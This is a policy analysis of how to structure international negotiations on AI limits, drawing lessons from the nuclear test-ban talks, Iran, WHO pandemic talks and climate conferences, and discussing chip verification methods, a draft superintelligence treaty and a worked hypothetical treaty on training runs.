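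The treaty's other monitoring methods provide a rough check on how much the long preparation for seismic monitoring helped. The final network also includes hydroacoustic stations and stations that detect radioactive material and infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. Scientists had shared little knowledge about these three newer methods before the talks, and Marshall's group had to explain to delegations what each could achieve. The group formed in late 1994 and had broad agreement on the networks about a year later. Long preparation was therefore not essential for designing a network, although Dahlman says the seismic system served as a template for the others.

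Science could answer some of the treaty's questions much better than others.

| Question | What science could contribute | What the 1996 treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the seismic stations be? | Trial results and records of each site's performance | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations |
| Was a tremor an explosion? | Strong evidence in many cases | The organisation supplies data and each government judges for itself |
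| When may inspectors enter a country? | An estimate of where the event happened | At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve |
| Which states must ratify? | Nothing | 44 named states |

Technical and political matters were closely connected in the rule on inspections. An inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so inspectors will miss the site if the network's estimate of its location is wrong by more than that. But better seismometers could not help the negotiators decide how many governments should have to approve an inspection. The draft had required a majority of the council, or 26 votes. In August 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, raised the number to 30 because he thought this was essential to bring agreement within reach. Egypt objected, arguing that an inspection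 should go ahead unless the request proved baseless.

The scientists' progress did not determine when the talks ended either. The first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in spring 1995. According to ACRONYM's disarmament report *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep the option of testing until it had elected a new president. According to Arnett's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, the negotiators still had not agreed at the end of 1994 on exactly what the treaty would prohibit. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, and Ramaker presented his final text 16 days later.

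The committee could act only by consensus, and India and Iran opposed the text. India wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament and disliked the rule on ratification. It also withdrew its four monitoring stations from the treaty, so the dispute about disarmament left gaps in the technical list of stations. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

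The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China and India have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Mexico had called this requirement the treaty's most serious shortcoming because any one of the 44 states could block entry into force. The monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The technical track therefore produced a working system that did not depend on the core agreement. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty is in force, because only the treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a country.

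### Checking what chips are doing

Verifying limits on AI development requires much more cooperation from the country being monitored than verifying limits on nuclear testing. A seismic station in Norway can record a nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan. A foreign observer may be able to find a large data centre in satellite images, but cannot readily tell whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

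In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments could find AI chips, check that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run, and confirm that a model presented for testing is the one in use. They assume that a well-resourced state may try to cheat.

| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centres | Foreign inspectors need access |
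| Chips report their own location | Their rough whereabouts, without a visit | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Inspectors rerun part of the declared work | The data centre's records are honest | Both sides must trust the computers used for the check |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run | Inspectors must check the equipment |
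| A secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the work its owner declared | The processor must resist tampering by a state |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects, including research | People must be willing and able to talk |

Servers at known places could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would show that a chip sold to Brazil had not gone to China, but it would not identify the building the chip was in.

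Slow connections between groups of chips can hinder training while still allowing everyday use. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a chip that answers a user's question only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. An owner could use them to run a chatbot without showing inspectors any code. This method probably needs only small changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had added a cable.

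A data centre could also account for its chips' time, as a nuclear plant accounts for its uranium. It would declare what the chips had done, let inspectors check samples, and show that the remaining time was too short for a prohibited run. The margin for error is small. Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips would need about 280,000 chip-hours for a run of that size. That is less than 4 per cent of the total, so inspectors who had verified 95 per cent of the chips' time could still not rule out a violation.

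A government whose models are being tested might submit a harmless model and use a more capable one. Some chips can run programs in a protected area where neither side can see the other's secrets, and inspectors could use this to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a state, and they point out that the tests are still unreliable for many important properties.

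A November 2024 paper on verification concludes that the vast majority of approaches need years of research and development. It estimates that one version of a secure processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Even if that work had begun when the paper was written, testing might only just be complete by late 2026, and the processors would still have to be installed. These estimates are rough and based on published research and conversations with experts. By contrast, seismologists had already run two worldwide trials of their monitoring methods when negotiations on the nuclear test ban began.

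Yet Scher and Thiergart also think that governments could probably verify many agreements quite soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips that can't report their location. This makes it difficult to leave verification entirely to engineers, because diplomats have to negotiate more access when the technology can do less. A government may care more about who enters its data centres than about the limit itself.

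Verification also affects the dispute over chip exports. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. A "chips for safety" deal would spread chips more widely, making its safety commitments harder to verify.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits than any government has accepted. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. The proposal is to stop the advance towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. Aaron Scher is also an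 author of the earlier assessment, so the paper's claim that governments could verify the agreement is not independent confirmation of that assessment.

The limits depend on how many operations a company uses to train a model:

- up to 10^22 operations, no permission is needed
- between 10^22 and 10^24, the authorities must approve and monitor the training
- above 10^24, training is prohibited

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum under these limits, so its developer could not lawfully train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

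The draft would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At half speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore guard reasonably well against secret runs above the upper limit, but only weakly against unapproved runs just above the lower limit. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 lets a data centre rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Those chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days.

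The draft also restricts some research, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Chip counts would not reveal a mathematician working on a better training method, so inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Governments might find the interviews harder to accept than cameras in a data centre, since inspectors would question scientists about their ideas.

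An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and other powerful states might join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. With only two members, the council could respond quickly, but either member could presumably block a decision. If inspectors suspected a violation at a Chinese data centre, China would be one of the two members judging the case. The draft partly addresses this problem by supporting each country's own efforts to check the other, much as the test-ban treaty leaves the final judgement to governments.

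Scher and colleagues propose starting verification before better technology is available. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, while the parties developed tamper-resistant devices that could later reduce the number of inspections. A technical body could reasonably decide how to count chips, where to put cameras and when a new device was reliable enough to replace a visit. Governments would still have to agree on inspectors' right of entry before any limit took effect.

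The limits themselves are harder to classify. The draft allows changes to them after the agreement is in force, and better training methods would create pressure to lower them. Lowering a limit from 10^24 to 10^23 could make some companies' next models illegal, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. A technical body that could make that change alone would be deciding what states may build. It would be safer for the experts to recommend a number and the council to adopt it, although this would be slower, and a member whose companies stood to lose could delay the change.

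### General duties first, limits later

Governments could instead begin with a framework convention, an option that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined for AI. The parties might accept general duties to prevent the loss of control over AI, report serious incidents and cooperate on verification research. They would negotiate limits on training in a protocol once verification methods were ready. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is already a framework convention, but it concerns human rights and contains no limits on training.

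This arrangement would let governments sign before anyone knew how to verify a limit. It would also give the technical work an official home, regular meetings and perhaps a budget. But nothing would restrict training in the meantime, and the protocol might come late or leave out the states that matter most. Earlier protocols varied in speed. Governments agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and on a protocol limiting harmful chemicals two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took a little over seven years to enter into force. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol.

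Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make verification harder, because chips may spread and more countries may learn to manufacture them. If so, a framework convention should start counting existing chips immediately, even if it leaves the training limits for later. Scher and colleagues also describe how to build up to their own agreement in stages, so the two approaches could overlap.

### Benefits as a reason to join

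Most countries have no company that could train a model near the limit. They would give up little by accepting the limit, but they would also have little reason to admit inspectors or police their own chip traders. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if that fails. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which states that forgo nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and other parties promise to help them obtain it.

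Benefit sharing could support verification if countries received computing time in monitored data centres instead of chips. A health ministry in Kenya, for example, could run a diagnostic model on computers that inspectors already monitor. The chips would be hard to resell, and the supplier could stop the service if the ministry used it for prohibited training. But the ministry might not want to depend on the service, because a foreign government could threaten to cut off its hospitals' access during an unrelated dispute.

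Benefit sharing requires more from the leading AI powers at the start than a framework convention does, but it gives other states a reason to accept real limits. It would also be difficult to postpone, because countries that accepted inspectors in return for computing power would want to know before signing how much they would receive and for how long. Developing countries took the same position on vaccines in the pandemic negotiations. The draft may be right that the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other state to join, but states that join under threat of sanctions are less likely to help inspectors find hidden chips.

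### Research as an excuse for delay

Governments can use technical talks to avoid a decision. The seismologists met for more than 17 years before the test-ban negotiations began, and the nuclear powers kept testing throughout. An official who opposed a ban could always say that the experts had not finished. That excuse would be even easier to make for officials who oppose limits on AI, since each new training method or chip design raises another question about verification.

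Dahlman replies that the group's work was seen neither as a substitute for political negotiations nor as a commitment to start them. He was defending his own group, but the record gives him some support. France and China delayed the treaty for reasons unrelated to seismology, and governments that wanted to keep testing would probably have refused a ban even without expert work to use as an excuse. When the political situation changed, the scientists needed only about two months to give negotiators a detailed plan. In 1963, by contrast, governments were willing to sign an agreement but left out underground tests, partly because the science was not ready.

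The reply is less reassuring for AI, because a group that took 17 years would end up designing checks for machines that nobody used any more. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the experts a deadline for their report and committing in advance to decide on a limit soon afterwards. The research would be useful even if the talks failed since, as Scher and Thiergart point out, governments could use many of the same methods to enforce their own laws.

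An early trial would help separate real technical problems from excuses. American and Chinese engineers could take turns hiding a training run on worthless data in a third country's data centre while the other team tried to find it. Both sides would learn how much access inspectors need without revealing a commercial model. The trial would also test deliberate concealment, which the seismologists could not test with earthquakes.

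Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings and publications are not enough for this kind of work. His group had a long-term mandate, official ties to the disarmament conference and only two chairmen in 20 years. The bodies that Washington and Beijing created in 2026 include no similar group for AI.

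## How to divide an AI negotiation: the cases compared

The United States and China do not yet have an expert group on verification. If they created one, they would have to decide who sits on it, when it reports and what depends on its work. Governments answered these questions differently in the eight cases compared here.

| Case | Core | Separated issue | Link | Deadline for the separated issue | Result |
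|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet talks, 1985–91 | Cuts in nuclear missiles | Missile defence | Soviet condition, dropped in 1987 and 1989 | None | Two missile treaties, none on missile defence |
| Nuclear test ban, 1976–96 | Ban on all nuclear tests | Design of seismic monitoring | None | None | Treaty not in force, but the monitoring network operates |
| Iran, 2015 and 2022 | Nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief | Past weapons work, then undeclared uranium | Timing in 2015, an Iranian demand in 2022 | December 2015, then June 2022 | Deal carried out from 2016, revival failed |
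| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Duties to prevent and respond to pandemics | Annex on pathogens and vaccines | Precondition for signature | May 2026, now May 2027 | Adopted, but closed for signature |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Human rights duties | HUDERIA, a risk assessment method | None | End of 2024 | Signed but not in force; method finished on time |
| UN dialogue on AI | None | Four themes | None | Review in September 2027 | A summary that governments did not negotiate |
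| Chip supply agreements | UAE framework and Pax Silica | Detailed diversion rules | None in the Pax Silica declaration; American licences control delivery | None | Both signed; Washington later restricted chips for Singapore |
| United States and China, 2026 | AI risk dialogue, with no core text | Chip controls | None declared | None | Incident channel agreed in principle |

In the two agreements that stalled over a separate track, the Pandemic Agreement and the revived Iran deal, governments whose consent mattered wanted something from that track before they would accept the core. The eight cases were chosen for their interest, so they can't show how often separation works, and each result has other explanations.

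### What belongs in the core

For each track, negotiators can ask whether every government they need would still sign the core agreement if the track produced nothing. In the Council of Europe's talks, those governments would apparently have signed without HUDERIA. Many African states would not sign the pandemic agreement without its annex.

A government's refusal matters less if the agreement can work without that government. A limit on very large training runs could work without a country that has few chips, but not without the United States or China.

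Governments may also say no in the hope of a concession, or change their minds, as Moscow did within four months of calling its package indivisible. It helps to work out what a government would lose if the track failed, since its public position may exaggerate the loss.

Negotiators can also split an issue between the core agreement and a parallel track, as they did in 2015 when they separated Iran's past conduct from its future conduct. In an AI treaty, the core agreement could give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, and a technical group could choose the cameras.

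### Who sits in each group

The seismologists who prepared for the test ban worked in the same narrow field, while the two delegations at the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 came to discuss different subjects. A group's mandate should therefore specify what kind of expert each government must send, and whether those experts can agree to anything without consulting their governments.

Groups small enough to do detailed work leave some countries out. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, notes that small groups in UN climate talks often have 20 to 60 members, and recommends telling everyone else who is in the group, what its mandate is and when it meets. A country outside the group should at least have a member of its coalition in it.

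Companies and laboratories can contribute without becoming members. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the pandemic working group planned a separate session with laboratories during its informal meetings in October 2026. A working group on chips could likewise question data-centre operators and then draft the rules without them.

### Who chairs, and to whom the group reports

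In the test ban talks, the verification and legal groups sent their drafts to one chairman, who could trade a point in one draft for a point in the other. The same two officials lead the US-China talks on both trade and AI, and only the presidents are above them, so nobody has the job of protecting the AI talks from a dispute over tariffs.

Governments guard their independence, yet they give the chairs of negotiations a lot of control. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains this by three problems that governments struggle to solve without a chair: the agenda becomes crowded or keeps changing, the parties hide what they would accept, and nobody can speak for the group to outsiders.

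Governments that hide their limits can miss a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. Suppose one government says it will accept no more than 5 inspections a year but would really accept 12. The other demands 20 but would settle for 10. Any number from 10 to 12 would suit both, but their public positions are 5 and 20. If each tells the chair its real limit in confidence, the chair can propose 11. But a chair whose own country wants more inspections can propose 12, and the others will not know that 10 was possible. In Tallberg's theory, chairs make agreement more likely and influence who gains from it.

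He expects chairs to have less room to favour themselves when every party must consent. States can also reduce this risk by electing a chair whose country has weak or moderate views on the subject. Or they can appoint co-chairs, as WHO's members did, because co-chairs can watch each other.

The article only sets out a theory, but in a book on the European Union, Tallberg concludes that governments holding the EU presidency made negotiations more efficient and influenced how the gains were distributed. These effects are more likely in the EU because the presidency rotates, and governments can tolerate a biased chair if their own turn is coming. The United States and China would have less reason to tolerate one in a single negotiation.

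### Evidence from climate conferences

Monheim compared the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, which ended without an agreed deal, with the one in Cancún in 2010, which adopted one. The governments' interests and relative power hardly changed between the two, so he looked for an explanation in how the Danish and Mexican hosts ran the talks. He interviewed 55 people, including senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials and the organisers, for about an hour on average.

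All respondents said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, and 97 per cent said it was exclusive. For Cancún, 76 per cent called the process transparent and 87 per cent called it inclusive. In Copenhagen, the Danes had privately written a compromise text, which leaked in the first week. Later, a group of 30 leaders worked on the final deal while 90 others waited outside. In Cancún, the Mexicans promised that there would be "no Mexican text" until late in the talks, consulted widely, and let any delegation join the informal groups.

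The Mexican foreign minister, who presided in Cancún, had the support of 95 per cent of the interviewees. She needed that support on the last night, when she declared a consensus on the package over Bolivia's lone objection. The Danish prime minister, by contrast, had told the closing session in Copenhagen that he did not know "your rules".

These numbers probably overstate how much the hosts mattered. The interviews Monheim quotes date from 2011, after both conferences, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as a well-run one. Cancún could also build on the compromise that leaders had reached in Copenhagen. Monheim discusses this "stepping stone" effect and accepts that even a perfect process cannot persuade governments to act against their interests. Global Policy's *Book Review* of his longer study finds the argument persuasive for talks that need consensus among parties whose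 interests overlap only narrowly. Most proposed AI negotiations fit this description.

His advice on openness needs one qualification. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) compares Copenhagen with the successful Paris conference of 2015, using 31 interviews and diplomats' written accounts. The French chairs held closed meetings near the end and proposed their own compromises, much as the Danes had tried to do, but this time the delegations accepted it. Walker and Biedenkopf attribute the difference to trust in the chairs' competence, fairness and goodwill. Much else had changed in the six years between the conferences, but the comparison suggests that delegations will accept closed meetings if they trust the chair.

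The bureau of the WHO working group had a smaller version of the Danish problem with its rejected draft of March 2026. It planned informal meetings for October, some led by co-facilitators, to prepare wording before the formal session.

Monheim also found that a lead organiser's negotiating experience mattered more than prior knowledge of the subject. An experienced diplomat from a country with no chip industry could therefore chair an AI negotiation's group on chips, and would be easier to find than a neutral chip expert.

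### Deadlines and preconditions

Iran stood to lose sanctions relief in 2015, and the inquiry into its past weapons work finished on schedule. The WHO working group faced no comparable loss when it missed its deadline in May 2026. UN members have since called for the talks to finish, as Cullinan reports, but there is no penalty for ignoring such appeals. Helen Clark, who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemics, said in May that the agreement could be two to three years from taking effect, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

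A firm date can also leave important questions unanswered, as happened when the IAEA's board closed Iran's file. It may be better to set one date on which the group must report whatever it has, and a second by which the main talks must decide what to do with it. An incomplete draft can still be useful, as Copenhagen's was. The pandemic talks now have rival African and European models for the annex. Buder notes that both include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which leaves a narrower dispute over where data should be kept and when companies' obligations begin.

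The Pandemic Agreement and START differ most on preconditions. The Pandemic Agreement has one, while Moscow settled for a right to withdraw from START. Moscow could rebuild missiles, at some expense, but a country that has shared a virus sequence cannot take it back. As a rough rule for negotiators, a right to withdraw is enough when a party can take back most of what it gave. Otherwise, the party that goes first needs a precondition or an exchange in small instalments.

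Parties that insist on a precondition must be willing to wait. South Africa told the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". A government that believes this will not settle for a weak annex just because others argue that the main text is finished.

### When a track fails, and when two tracks collide

Some party usually prefers the fallback that applies if a track fails, so it has a reason to let the track fail. The members of Pax Silica set no detailed rules on diversion, so American export law applied, which suited Washington and later hurt Singapore. In Vienna in 2022 the parties had no fallback, so a nearly finished text went unused. A good fallback keeps some protection in place, but every side still prefers the full agreement.

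Tracks can also overlap, as the UN's working group on data governance found. The Council of Europe avoided this because its full committee had the authority to decide what went into the treaty and what went into the HUDERIA method. An AI negotiation needs a small steering group that can assign each clause to one track and settle disputes over these assignments within days.

### A worked example: a limit on training runs

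Suppose five states negotiate a treaty with a three-year ban on using more than 10^27 operations to train an AI model. The states and all the numbers are invented.

- Leader designs most of the world's AI chips and trains the largest models.
- Challenger trains models almost as large but buys many of its chips abroad.
- Host rents out data centres to foreign companies.
- Two Importers have few chips, but traders can move chips through their ports.

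They aim to sign after 12 months, and divide the subject as follows.

| Issue | In the core treaty | Left to a track | Track reports in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | The limit, its term, and who may change it | Nothing | – |
| Incident notification | Nothing | The whole subject | Month 6 |
| Verification | A list of large data centres and the right to inspect them | Equipment and sampling methods | Month 9 |
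| Benefit sharing | A minimum amount of computing time each year for the Importers | How to apply and which uses qualify | Month 15 |
| Chip diversion | A duty to prevent it, and interim measures | Rules on registering chips and checking buyers | Month 18 |

Incident notification can be a separate agreement because all five states gain from warnings whether or not they agree on a limit. It can start in month 6 as a political declaration and continue even if the treaty fails.

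Verification is the only issue that needs a precondition. A state cannot undo what a rival learns from a secret training run, so the limit takes effect only after inspectors have visited every data centre on the list. Because the condition requires only visits, no expert group can hold up the treaty by failing to agree. A state could still refuse a visit, but it would have to do so openly.

The rules on diversion can wait longer because a small number of missing chips would take years to exceed the limit. At half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10^15 operations a second. In three years, 10,000 of them would perform about 9.5 × 10^26 operations, just short of the limit. With 100,000, a prohibited run would take less than four months. The states can therefore sign before the diversion rules are complete if they are confident of noticing a loss well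 before it reaches 10,000 chips. This reasoning would fail if someone secretly added the missing chips to a declared data centre, so inspectors would also have to check for extra machines.

The group's mandate might read:

> The Working Group on Chip Diversion shall draft a protocol to prevent the transfer or remote rental of AI chips from an approved user or purpose to an unapproved one. Each party shall send one licensing or customs official and one engineer. The group shall elect one co-chair from a state that exports chips and one from a state that imports them, and report to the plenary every three months. It may propose rules for registering chips, checking buyers and tracing missing chips. It shall not decide which states may buy chips, change the training limit, or delay the treaty's signature or entry into force. It shall deliver its draft by month 18. Where members disagree, the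 co-chairs shall set out each version with the reasons for it, and the plenary shall choose between them within 90 days.

Until the protocol takes effect, four interim measures apply from the day of signature:

- Each state reports every three months how many advanced chips it has and where they are.
- Exporters report every shipment of more than 500 chips, and the receiving state confirms its arrival.
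- Data centres keep records of customers who rent more than 750 chips.
- States may go on applying their own export controls.

If the plenary cannot choose a text in time, these measures continue for the rest of the treaty's term. Both Leader and Host would have a reason to finish the protocol, because Leader would have no right to trace a missing shipment abroad and could still block Host's chips without explanation. If the reports show more than 10,000 chips missing, counted in H100 equivalents, the plenary meets within 14 days. If nobody has accounted for the chips after another 60 days, any party may suspend its obligation to observe the limit.

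### Who would object

Leader would want the diversion protocol finished before it signed. It would fear that Challenger would accept the limit, collect chips through the Importers, and be ready to overtake it when the three years ended. The interim count partly addresses this fear, but not Leader's other worry, that a few hundred chips could help Challenger's armed forces without coming near the training limit. Leader would have to keep using its own export controls to guard against that.

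Host would object to recording its customers, who might move to a country outside the treaty. It would probably ask for the records to stay confidential unless chips went missing. The Importers would remember the pandemic talks and distrust any benefit left for later, so the core includes a minimum amount of computing time. They would still argue about how large the minimum should be. Leader would supply most of the computing time and might prefer to offer it in data centres that inspectors already visit.

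Challenger has the most serious objection, which is that it would be accepting inspectors and a limit that preserves Leader's advantage while Leader could still refuse to sell it chips. The mandate was written to keep that question away from the diversion group. Challenger may sign anyway if it fears a dangerous training run enough to want the limit for its own sake. But if it would refuse to sign without more chips, then however well the mandate is drafted, chip sales fail the test for a separate track and belong in the core, where the negotiators would again be bargaining over chips for safety.

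### Signs that a track is causing trouble

A track may be stalling the core agreement if:

- the core's deadline moves whenever the track's does
- delegations put brackets back around agreed core text and give the track as their reason
- a minister or president publicly makes signature depend on the track, as Iran's president did in August 2022
- experts spend whole sessions on definitions that decide who must pay or open their doors

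Different signs suggest that governments are using a track to bury an issue:

- the group may only study the subject, and nobody has to respond to its report
- members repeat the same arguments at every meeting, as in the US-Soviet group on defence and space
- governments replace experts or senior officials with people who cannot agree to anything
- a promised meeting passes without a new date
- interim measures lapse and no one asks to renew them

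None of these is proof. The second session of the US-China AI dialogue, for example, may be late only because officials were still arguing over the agenda. Slow work on a difficult text can also look like obstruction. Comparing the number of disputed passages in successive drafts gives a better idea of progress, although some of those passages may be close to agreement.

A chair who suspects a delegation of stalling can offer to provide part of what it says it wants right away. In the example, Leader might say that it cannot sign because chips are leaking to Challenger. The chair could then propose starting the chip count that month, before anyone signs. If Leader accepts, it is probably worried about the leaks. If it refuses and cannot say what is wrong with the count, the other delegations should suspect that it has a different objection to the treaty.
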